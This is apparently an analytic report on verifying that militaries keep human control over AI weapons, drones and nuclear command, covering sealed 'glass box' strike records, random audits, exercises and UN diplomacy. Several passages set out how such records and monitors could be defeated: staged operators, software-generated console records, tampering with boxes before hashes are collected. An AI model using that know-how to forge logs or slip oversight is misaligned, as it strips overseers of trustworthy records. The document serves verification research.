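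On a drone, this could show that the image-recognition model inspectors had approved, not a substitute, identified a vehicle as a tank. The proof would take a lot of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which proving a single step of the work of Llama-13B, a language model with 13 billion internal values, took 803 seconds on an A100 data-centre chip. A drone's image-recognition model can be far smaller, and the drone's owner could compute the proof after the flight, so computing time may not be the main obstacle.

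The proof does not show that the camera image was genuine, that the drone waited for an operator after identifying the tank, or that the approved model was the only program running. An unapproved program could have fired the weapon while the approved model produced valid proofs.

Much of the recent technical work on verification is about large models in data centres, not weapons. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), for example, lists audit trails that are hard to falsify and hardware that can attest to what AI developers have done. Even for those models, the most demanding checks are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI. The top level combines surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and the scheme's designers call it "not yet technically and organizationally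 feasible".

The commission's judgement is therefore too sweeping if it means that inspectors could learn nothing, but it holds for the most important promise, that weapons will need a human's approval. No known method lets inspectors examine a drone today and guarantee that it will need that approval next month.

### Rules that inspectors could check by eye

States could avoid the software problem by banning a type of machine that anyone can recognise. CNAS gives the example of swarms of small drones that attack people. A ban on only the autonomous ones would be hard to check, so states could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles, not only nuclear-armed ones, because inspectors could see a missile more easily than they could tell what was in its warhead.

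Altmann considers the furthest version of this idea, a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Inspectors could check for bomb bays, machine guns and the points under a wing where weapons attach. He thinks this ban would be best for both security and verification but is no longer realistic, because around 40 countries have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Small drones are also harder to check by eye, because soldiers can tape a grenade to a civilian model in minutes.

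A rule based on visible features also restricts a state more than the promise it replaces. China has said that humans will control its weapons, which lets it keep as many armed drones as it likes. A ban on a type of drone would require China to give up even the remotely operated ones, which already comply with that promise. Such a ban is most plausible for machines that few armies have bought yet.

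The superpowers made a similar choice in 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two sides could not agree, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection, and kept a narrower ban that was easier to check.

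### Test practices from American and Chinese experts

Inspectors and hosts would also need to agree on what counts as a good test. A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, including academics and former officials, worked on this in unofficial talks for nearly two years and finished a white paper in December 2024. Participants from Russia also joined earlier meetings. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the 22 practices the group recommended.

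Several of the model practices directly concern human control. The fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, says armies should find out whether operators can supervise an AI system under operational conditions, so that commanders and operators remain responsible for targeting decisions. It also says armies should test a system before and after deployment, and again before using it in a different environment. It recommends special care with weapons that keep learning in the field, because these can end up in states that nobody has tested.

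The experts also said that, where national security allows, states should consider publishing how they decide how rigorous a test should be, how they rate possible accidents and how they conduct legal reviews. In their view, governments should also consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, including whether an investigation should go beyond the country concerned, as well as which practices could become part of a binding agreement and how to enforce it.

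"Verification" in "TEVV" (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is an engineering term for checking that a system meets its specification, and the army that owns the weapon does the checking. Under these practices the PLA could test a drone thoroughly, publish its procedure and keep every result secret. No foreigner would choose the drone, watch the trial or confirm that the same software later went to the troops. The experts did not speak for their governments, so China is not committed to any of the 22 practices.

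Shared practices could still supply an agreed standard for judging results, which is part of what Fujimoto and Benz find missing. If both countries tested operators' ability to stop a drone under the same kinds of jamming, a future inspector would not have to invent the test. The PLA may also want better tests for its own reasons. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts appear worried that the PLA's standards and testing practices are not robust enough.

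## Can secure records show that a human ordered an attack?

Inspectors might be able to establish after an attack whether a person ordered it, even if they cannot rule out beforehand that a drone will attack by itself. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to ban autonomous weapons, sketches a way to do this. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) argues that it is more practical to check that an accountable person decided on each use of force than to check that a state has no autonomous weapons.

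The scheme assumes a treaty that requires a human in the loop for every attack by a remotely operated weapon. An operator who only watches would not meet this requirement. The only exceptions would be defences against incoming missiles and shells, because people are too slow to respond to them.

### Recordings that the army keeps

The operator's console and the weapon would each record the engagement, and the army would keep both recordings. The console and the weapon would each have a sealed device that computes a hash of the recording and stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public. An international body would collect the hashes and later ask for selected recordings.

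Suppose an operator fires a drone's missile at an armoured vehicle on 3 March:

1. Before the flight, the operator and the responsible commander insert physical keys that identify them. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The operator marks the vehicle on the screen at 14:03:05 and presses the fire button at 14:03:12. The console records what the screen showed, the operator's hands and both commands.
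3. The console's glass box stores a hash of this recording with the time of the fire command.
4. The missile leaves the drone at 14:03:13. The drone's glass box detects the launch and stores the time with a hash of the drone's own data.
5. The console's box sends its hash and time stamp to the drone's box by radio.
6. In April, inspectors visit the base, check that the boxes work and copy their contents. They do not see any video.
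7. In September, the international body picks this attack at random. The army hands over the recordings, and inspectors compute the hashes again.

If the hashes match, the inspectors have the original files. They can check that the fire command came before the launch, and that the drone's box contains the console's hash, which shows that the drone and console were in contact. Then they can watch the video. The drone's and console's clocks would have to agree closely, or an attack that a human did order could appear to have started before the command.

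Altmann expects the delay to last months, probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer affect the fighting. Inspectors could also choose an attack because it looked suspicious.

A loitering munition would destroy its own glass box when it hit the target, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack and that the station compute and store both hashes. This removes an important safeguard, because inspectors would have only data from the station's equipment to check, and no device that had been on the weapon. Many of the drones in Ukraine are loitering munitions, and Altmann says the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

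### What does a matching hash prove?

A matching hash proves that nobody altered the recording after the box computed the hash, but not that the recording was true when the army made it. If a computer issued the fire command while a soldier rested a hand on the controls, the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

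Even the narrower guarantee depends on who controls the box. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, notes that chains of hashes protect entries made before an attacker compromises the log, and that trusting a log's operator fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. An army accused of using autonomous weapons would be a party to the dispute. Until inspectors copy the hashes, the army holds both the recordings and the boxes, so if it could break into a box, it could replace both the recordings and the hashes. Collecting the hashes frequently would shorten that period. Altmann suggests that inspectors could also download them remotely, over a secure channel.

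The army could also refuse to hand over a recording. Iran and the IAEA had a similar arrangement in 2021, when cameras at the Karaj centrifuge workshop kept recording but the agency could not see the data. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, Iran was to keep the data from the original cameras until the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal, which they never did. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it could not restore its lost knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production. A treaty on autonomous weapons could treat a missing recording as a violation, with some allowance for genuine accidents, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

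### How many attacks would inspectors need to audit?

Inspectors would not have to watch every recording. If a share *v* of attacks lacked human control and they audited *n* attacks at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be:

*1 − (1 − v)ⁿ*

If 2% of attacks lacked human control, 50 audits would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one such attack, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. With 150 audits, the chance would be about 95%. These figures assume that the army logs every attack and that inspectors recognise every false record. The table shows what happens when those assumptions fail.

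| Situation, if 2% of attacks lack human control | Share of records inspectors would recognise as violations | 50 audits | 100 audits | 150 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army logs every attack and inspectors recognise every false record | 2% | 64% | 87% | 95% |
| Inspectors recognise only half of the false records | 1% | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| The army also leaves half of the violations out of the log | about 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 53% |
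| The army leaves all violations out of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors' chance of finding violations depends much more on the number of attacks they audit than on the share. Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). If 2% of 200,000 strikes, or 4,000, lacked human control, inspectors who audited 150 strikes would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, despite checking less than 0.1% of the total. If only 200 lacked human control, they would need about 3,000 audits for the same chance.

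Ukraine's use of DELTA, its battlefield data system, also suggests that an army can keep records on this scale during a war. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and in 2026 one of its modules replaced two paper reporting forms. But Ukraine keeps these records for itself, and they mainly show what a drone hit rather than who chose the target.

Soldiers can also game a log. In Ukraine, units earn points for confirmed hits and can spend them on equipment, so analysts in Kyiv check videos of the hits. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, one soldier complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits.

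### Attacks missing from the log

An army could keep some drones without glass boxes and use them for autonomous attacks. Gubrud and Altmann would require armies to register every remotely operated weapon, so any unregistered weapon that inspectors found would be a violation, even if it had never been fired. This works better for large drones than for small ones that soldiers can assemble in a workshop.

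Inspectors could also look for attacks that are missing from the log. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet, and forensic analysis of drone wreckage could add evidence. If a video showed a drone hitting a truck, inspectors could ask the army for the matching record.

A time stamp alone would rarely show that a human ordered a particular attack. At Ukraine's rate of 6,600 strikes a day, one occurs about every 13 seconds, so an army could match almost any unlogged attack to the record of another strike made at about the same time. The sealed record would therefore also need to include the location, which Gubrud mentioned in 2014 only as a possibility.

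### Staged operators and jammed links

An army that logged its autonomous attacks would have to fake the evidence that a human ordered them. It could put soldiers at consoles to press buttons after a computer had chosen the targets, or feed the console a fabricated video. Random selection makes this harder, because the army wouldn't know which attacks inspectors would choose and would have to fake the evidence for every autonomous one. It would also have to finish each fake before the glass box computed the hash. Inspectors could look for mismatches between the console's video and the drone's own data.

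This works well against crude forgery but less well against a program that generates the console record automatically. Inspectors would have to check that the console's camera and buttons feed the glass box directly, with no computer in between that could replace their signals. That would require some of the hardware inspection the scheme was meant to avoid, although inspecting the console would reveal less than inspecting the drone's targeting software.

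Jamming can make an attack that a human ordered look suspicious. An operator might approve a target a moment before the enemy cuts the radio link, so the console's hash never reaches the drone. Jamming might also stop a loitering munition from sending its final data. Inspectors could accept an occasional gap in the records if the rest of the evidence fitted, and look more closely at units with many gaps.

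Some drones use image recognition to follow a target through the last part of the flight. Kallenborn notes that such a drone may still have a human in the loop, because a person can select the target first. For these drones, the console would have to seal its record when the person selects the target. But if the drone lost its link and then started following a different vehicle, that record would not show the change. The treaty could require drones to abort in that situation, but this would make them easier to defeat by jamming.

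### Approval without judgement

A genuine recording of a person approving a real target may still show very little human control. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their account. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had accepted. On either account, an audit that checked only for a human command would have passed the attacks.

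A check of such records would probably have passed the American strike on the school in Minab, in which Tefera and colleagues believe people deferred to Maven. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Experiments support the concern, although none reproduced a real strike. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The task was deliberately ambiguous and participants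 never learned whether they had been right, which probably made them more willing to defer to the robot.

Kahn and colleagues found less deference among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct versus 52%), so they had less reason to change their answers.

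The recordings could help inspectors recognise nominal approval. They would show how long the operator looked at each target and whether the screen displayed the camera picture or only a label such as "tank". If the log also included rejected targets, inspectors could calculate how often operators overruled the machine. Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard, under which a commander must hold fire unless they have enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

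The time an operator took to approve one attack would not show whether they had considered it. An operator who has followed a tank for an hour may reasonably approve an attack in two seconds, while another may wait a minute without thinking. A pattern across many approvals would be more informative. If a unit's operators approved 500 proposed targets in a row, each within five seconds of first seeing it, inspectors could reasonably doubt that anyone was making a decision. States would still have to agree on which patterns to treat as suspect.

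### What the records would give away

The recordings would show inspectors how good a drone's camera is, how its crew works and which targets the army considers worth attacking. The delay protects a particular operation, but not the details of a camera that may stay in service for decades. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details. For example, the army could hash the parts of a recording separately, then release the video of the operator's hands and prove that it belonged to the sealed record without releasing the rest. But the more the army withheld, the harder it would be for inspectors to spot a staged approval.

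Anyone who stole the international body's database could learn from its time stamps when attacks took place and how many there were. Gubrud and Altmann say a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. Collecting the hashes and time stamps later would protect the army but give it more time to tamper with the boxes. As a compromise, the army could deposit one combined hash every evening, covering all of that day's attacks, and hand over the detailed list months later.

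An enemy might also capture a drone with its glass box inside. The enemy would learn little from the box's design, which would already be public, but if the box contained a secret key for proving its identity, the enemy could use the key to forge records. Each box would therefore need its own key, which the international body could cancel once the army reported the loss. The army could not hide an attack by claiming that the enemy had captured the drone, because the console's box would still have a record.

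### Has anyone built it?

Nobody appears to have published a prototype, simulation or field test of the full scheme since 2013. In 2024 Altmann still listed simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating as work to be done.

The closest designs solve only parts of the problem. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) describes a tamper-proof recorder that would store a drone's sensor data and its responses. The recorder is only a concept, and its records would go to the drone's owner. *On Using Blockchains for Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS) Drones Operation* (2022) proposes protected storage on both a drone and its ground station, much like the paired glass boxes. The design is for civilian drones, and its simulation environment was still under development.

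Altmann sees no big technical hurdle, since armies already record remotely controlled attacks and the necessary software is widely used. He is probably right about the recording and the hashes. It is much harder to build a sealed device that an army can keep for months and take into battle but cannot fool, and no test shows that anyone can do it.

### What could China record in peacetime?

The scheme produces evidence about attacks only after a state has used force. Gubrud argues that the risk of exposure should be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons. That may be true in a long war, but a state that expected to win within days might not care what an audit found a year later. And since the PLA is not fighting a war, inspectors would have no attacks to audit.

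Verification could start with exercises. China would fit glass boxes to the drones and consoles of certain units to create a sealed record each time a crew fired a weapon or simulated an attack. Observers could count the drones and munitions used and compare the totals with the log, which is much easier on a range than in battle. The number of records to audit would also be manageable. If a unit made 300 practice attacks in a year and six lacked human control, auditing 150 attacks at random would have a more than 98% chance of finding at least one of the six.

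Exercises would also allow a better test of judgement. Organisers could place civilian buses among the targets, label some of the buses as armoured vehicles in the software, and see how often operators refused to attack them. A crew that approved an attack on every bus would fail even if its records were authentic.

China would have to accept a stricter rule than the one it has proposed before secure records could show that a human ordered each attack. Its 2022 working paper allows highly autonomous weapons as long as people can suspend them. Under that rule, a soldier could supervise 200 drones, never press the stop button, and so give no command for a glass box to record. The records could show that the soldier was present and had a working link to the drones, but not that anyone had decided on each attack.

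Altmann thinks states could use secure records as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. China could record an exercise, deposit hashes of the recordings with a trusted intermediary, and later release the recordings that the intermediary chose. If China made the choice itself, it could release only the most favorable ones.

Clean exercise records would show what the crews had practised, but the PLA could switch off the boxes or install different software on the first day of a war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers adapting secure devices for AI chips to drones, also acknowledges that a state could stop verification and break its commitment at any moment. It suggests that the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted verification and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. In an arrangement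 with China, American drones would have to carry the same boxes.

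## How could human control of AI in command systems be checked?

Gubrud and Altmann's glass box can record the moment when an operator presses a fire button. A headquarters that uses AI may have no comparable moment, because the software mainly influences decisions earlier, when it sorts and ranks the information the commander sees.

Command systems are harder to inspect than drones, which inspectors can count and take apart in samples, because they consist mostly of software, data links and people spread over many sites. The American nuclear command system has more than 200 components, and some of its early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Nobody outside a bunker can tell which programs run inside it. The networks are also very secret, because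 the information an inspector would want, such as which program feeds which screen, could help an enemy plant false data.

AI can also shape a decision that a person formally takes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, can leave the person responsible for the final decision merely watching the machine make it. The general's signature on the order would look the same whether or not this had happened.

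### From a warning to an order

Suppose that at 02:10 a Chinese satellite detects a bright heat source over the Pacific that might be a missile launch. The table shows how the warning moves through a simplified command system.

| Step | What AI could do | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor detects the heat source | Distinguish a missile's exhaust from a fire or reflected sunlight | The raw data and the software's score |
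| Analysts assess the warning | Combine satellite and radar data and estimate the size of the attack | The assessment, and any analyst's objection |
| Staff prepare options | Rank possible responses and predict the enemy's reaction | The options shown to the leader, and those the software dropped |
| The leader decides | Summarise the situation on a screen | A recording of the meeting and the time it took |
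| Staff send the order | Route the message around damaged links | The codes that prove the order is genuine |
| Crews launch | Update the missiles' targets | A record of what the crews did at their consoles |

All of these traces would stay on China's computers. A foreign government might see the heat source with its own satellites and would see a launch, but it would learn almost nothing about the steps in between.

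Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 Soviet alarm partly because the satellites showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be much larger. If software had merged the evidence into one message, such as "attack, 97% confidence", he would have had less reason to disagree. An inspector could therefore check whether the duty officer sees each sensor's readings separately.

Separate readings matter even if the software is very accurate, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Take some invented numbers. On each day of a tense week, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. The software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. When it does raise an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%:

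*0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09*

An officer who always trusted the software would pass on about ten false alarms for every real one. In practice nobody knows the true rates. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide the data to train such systems properly.

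### Which of these steps does the Lima promise cover?

The statement Xi and Biden made in Lima in 2024 covers the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, but that none has fully specified which actions this includes. Some states take human control to mean a human in the loop, others a human on the loop.

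Government statements also cover different steps. The US Congress said in a statement of policy for 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that carrying out a president's order to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions", whatever AI does in support. That applies to the last two rows of the table. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France also covers informing decisions, so it applies to the early rows too.

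The term "nuclear command, control and communications" has different meanings in China and the United States. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, according to Su and colleagues, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. If the two countries promised to keep AI out of some part of "nuclear command", Washington might think the promise covered an early-warning radar, but Beijing might not.

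Chinese specialists also worry about the early steps. In January 2025, two months after the Lima meeting, Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, wrote that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems could make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency. The Lima wording does not address this problem.

The time available also affects how much control a person has. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who wants to retaliate before it lands has only minutes to decide once the analysts have finished. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, and says that China may be moving towards it. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's Rocket Force, said in 2020 that China could already retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, with a reaction time "within a few minutes".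 In that time the leader might do little more than accept or reject what the software had put together. Su and colleagues had not found AI directly tied to launch-on-warning efforts by October 2025, although several nuclear-armed states had explored using AI for early warning.

### How the nuclear powers voted

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, not only of the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

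The resolution does not provide for anyone to check the doctrines. Mexico, which proposed it, assured other delegations that it contained no new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The Assembly asked states to report on how they put human control into practice, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A state that did everything in the resolution would still only be reporting on itself.

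The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, so no nuclear-armed state supported the text. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the issue among themselves before the Assembly did. The three Western powers objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Pakistan wanted it to cover more risks and to recognise that nuclear states run their systems differently.

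RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Those powers gave reasons that differed from one another, so the description leaves China's objection unclear.

None of these votes was a rejection of human control. France and Britain had already promised it, and the text they voted against recorded that promise. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records India's delegate saying that humans would take any decision to use India's nuclear weapons. The delegate said India was abstaining because the concepts needed more work and the resolution should not stigmatise a whole technology. The nuclear powers seem to object to being told how to run their command systems, and perhaps to having to explain them.

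Some supporters were dissatisfied too. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text overlooked the specific features of human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about follow-up. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, who still "elected to turn their back".

The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal for human control at their first review conference, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

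### What evidence could China offer?

The simplest step would be for China to publish a doctrine on what AI may and may not do in nuclear command. Its next white paper on arms control could include a single sentence stating, for example, that no software may send a launch order or remove a warning from the duty officer's screen. That would give other governments something definite to ask about.

China could also describe who authorises a launch. India has said publicly that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise one, on advice from an executive council. The United States has described the roles of the defence secretary and senior advisers, including the secretary's role in approving nuclear plans. Neither country revealed codes or locations. Publishing such a description would not prove it accurate, but a defector or a leaked manual might later contradict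 it, which gives the government some reason to be accurate.

Insiders have been the main source of information about human control of a command system before. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could pass launch orders to Soviet missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. Outsiders learned how it worked largely from former Soviet officers and designers after the Cold War. They said that a small crew in a bunker still had to send the order, and satellites could not have shown this.

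China could also invite foreign officers to a training console and show them that a launch requires several people to act. Visitors to a retired launch control centre in South Dakota, now a museum, can see the two consoles where officers had to turn their keys together. The foreign officers would learn how the training console works, but they would have to take China's word that the operational ones are the same, and they would not see the software that produces the warning.

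Exercises with observers could test judgement as well as equipment. In a replica warning centre, organisers could send a crew a mixture of real-looking attacks and false alarms, and observers could count how many false alarms the crew rejected. If a crew would wrongly accept one in ten, observers would need 29 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen:

*1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95*

The Federation of American Scientists recommends similar tests for the Pentagon's use, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and with simulated attacks on the AI. But a crew that knows foreigners are watching will be unusually careful, and the national leader is unlikely to take part. Organisers would also have to keep the replica separate from the real network. In November 1979 an American training scenario got into the live warning system and looked like a large Soviet attack for several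 minutes.

Talks between experts could settle the definitions that any proof would need, though they can't supply the proof itself. Su and colleagues cite a dialogue that Chinese and American experts have already held on cyber threats to nuclear command. The experts identified several dangers, including spying on nuclear networks and attacks on systems with both military and civilian uses, even if the attacker does not mean to affect nuclear operations. The danger of spying helps explain why China would not let inspectors into those networks, since a thorough inspection would look much like a successful hack to the country being inspected.

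### Nuclear weapons on vehicles without a crew

Compliance would be easier to observe under one proposed rule, a ban on uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would have to exempt missiles, which also have no crew but normally leave their launchers only after someone has ordered an attack. An uncrewed submarine, by contrast, might spend weeks at sea with its warhead, often out of radio contact, and its owner would then have to rely on software to keep it from attacking. A crewed submarine could attack only if people on board acted.

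Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. According to the United Nations, the American delegate said Russia had tested it during the committee's 2025 session. Russia would probably refuse to give it up. China and the United States could more easily agree on a ban between themselves, since neither is publicly known to have deployed a similar weapon.

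Satellites could spot large uncrewed submarines in port or under construction, and inspectors could check an aircraft for a cockpit and a submarine for crew quarters. They could also use radiation detectors to look for a warhead, as American inspectors did with Soviet missile canisters under the INF Treaty. None of these checks would work on a submerged submarine. A conventional drone that had no nuclear weapon on board during an inspection could be given one a month later, if its weapons bay was big enough.

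Inspectors also could not treat a cockpit as proof that an aircraft will carry a crew. The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber to fly with or without one.

Checking compliance with the ban would verify only a small part of the promise. A submarine captain could obey an order from a leader misled by software, and inspectors would find nothing wrong on the submarine. The ban's advantage is that a violation would involve a physical object, which other governments could photograph or follow.

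### A state that proves its own conduct

UNIDIR has set out an approach called demonstrative verification, in which the state that made a commitment is responsible for proving that it complies, using its own transparency measures. This is attractive to a secretive military, which can choose measures that reveal little and doesn't have to let inspectors search for violations.

The approach should work best for acts that are visible and hard to fake. For instance, China might store the warheads for its land-based missiles away from the launchers and keep the roads between them in view of satellites. Software alone could not then start a nuclear attack with those missiles, because people would first have to fetch and fit the warheads, which would probably take several hours. Analysts believe China kept most of its warheads this way for decades.

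This demonstration would make the storage sites tempting targets, and China could no longer launch those missiles on warning, an ability Washington thinks China is trying to acquire. The arrangement would not cover submarines, whose missiles need to carry warheads at sea.

The approach is much weaker for the software itself. China could show visitors a console that needs two keys, but it can't show them that no other route to a launch exists. Similarly, visitors to a warning centre without AI couldn't tell whether another centre uses it. And if China chooses what to demonstrate, the evidence is not independent. Letting foreigners choose the site or the date would help, but China would lose some of the secrecy that made the approach attractive.

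### Software that advises a headquarters

Conventional headquarters would be easier to check than nuclear ones because they make many decisions, so patterns show up, and their secrets are less dangerous to reveal. The PLA has asked companies for many kinds of decision-support software, and other armies already use such software heavily.

Sealed records could help here as they could with drones, but the log would need different contents. A recording of an officer approving a target would not show the targets that the software ranked too low for the officer to see. A useful log would contain the full list of proposals, the data behind each one with its date, their order on the screen, and any changes the officer made.

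How often officers overrule the software is hard to interpret. If they reject 1% of its proposals, the software may be excellent, or the officers may be approving them without thinking. Inspectors could test which is true by giving officers old cases again with the ranked list of targets shuffled. If the officers mostly picked the same targets as before, they would be using their own judgement, but if they picked whatever was now at the top, the software would in effect be choosing.

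Staffing offers a cruder check that reveals much less. If ten officers each spend eight hours a day approving targets, and the headquarters approves 600 targets a day, they can give each one eight minutes on average:

*10 × 8 × 60 / 600 = 8 minutes*

If the daily total rises to 4,800 targets with the same staff, the average review time falls to one minute per target. An inspector could calculate this from the duty roster and the daily total, without seeing any individual target. The average is only an upper limit on attention, since the officers may have spent far less time on review. It also doesn't distinguish an empty tank in a field from an apartment block. But if the limit is 20 seconds, human control can't be meaningful, regardless of what the training manuals require.

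A rule could set a minimum time for human review of each target. This would give a threshold for when AI "excessively" affects war decisions, which the Chinese defence ministry has complained about. The PLA and the Pentagon would probably both resist such a rule for urgent targets, because they want AI largely for its speed.

Reviews after an operation can catch errors that timing and approval records miss. Before the American strike on the school in Minab, the outdated data could have misled officers even if they had spent an hour on the target. A reviewer would have to trace the school's entry to its source, find out when anyone last checked it, and determine whether the officers could see how old it was.

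Armies usually review themselves, but they can let others see the findings. In 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on false alarms in the American missile warning system, including one that investigators traced to a faulty computer chip. Foreign governments could read how the errors had occurred and how people had caught them. China could publish a similar report on errors in an exercise, although other governments would want to know who had chosen the reviewers and what they had been allowed to see.

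### Is an unchecked promise worth having?

RSIS argues that the UN resolution, though nonbinding, gives future talks a reference point. A declaration can also have effects at home, because an officer or engineer who objects to an automated system can quote a leader's public statement that humans will decide on nuclear use.

Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the nuclear promise. Few rulers would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them, least of all in a system as centralised as China's. The main reason to build one would be fear of a surprise attack that killed the leadership, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Without that fear, China would probably do what it promised in Lima even if nobody had asked it to. This makes the promise believable, but it also means other governments learned little from it.

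Critics have a point that these commitments can give false comfort. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. If a government thinks the two presidents' one-sentence promise in Lima settled the nuclear problem, it may pay less attention to AI in early warning, where a mistake is more likely and the promise does not apply.

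Relying on an unchecked declaration is much harder to justify for conventional decision support. Every army gains from moving faster than its opponent, so each has an ongoing reason to shorten deliberation, and nobody has defined how much is enough. A spokesman's remark would give an American commander no evidence that a PLA headquarters would pause for careful human thought in a crisis, and a Chinese commander would be in the same position with the Pentagon.

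## Would monitoring AI chips and data centres help?

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, rather than with weapons or headquarters. A finished model is a file that anyone can copy or hide, but the equipment that trains the largest models is much harder to conceal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites Llama 3, a language model that Meta trained on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta published data on 54 days of the training, or about 21 million chip-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, so Meta's cluster would have needed about 16 megawatts.

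New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the fast memory that the best AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

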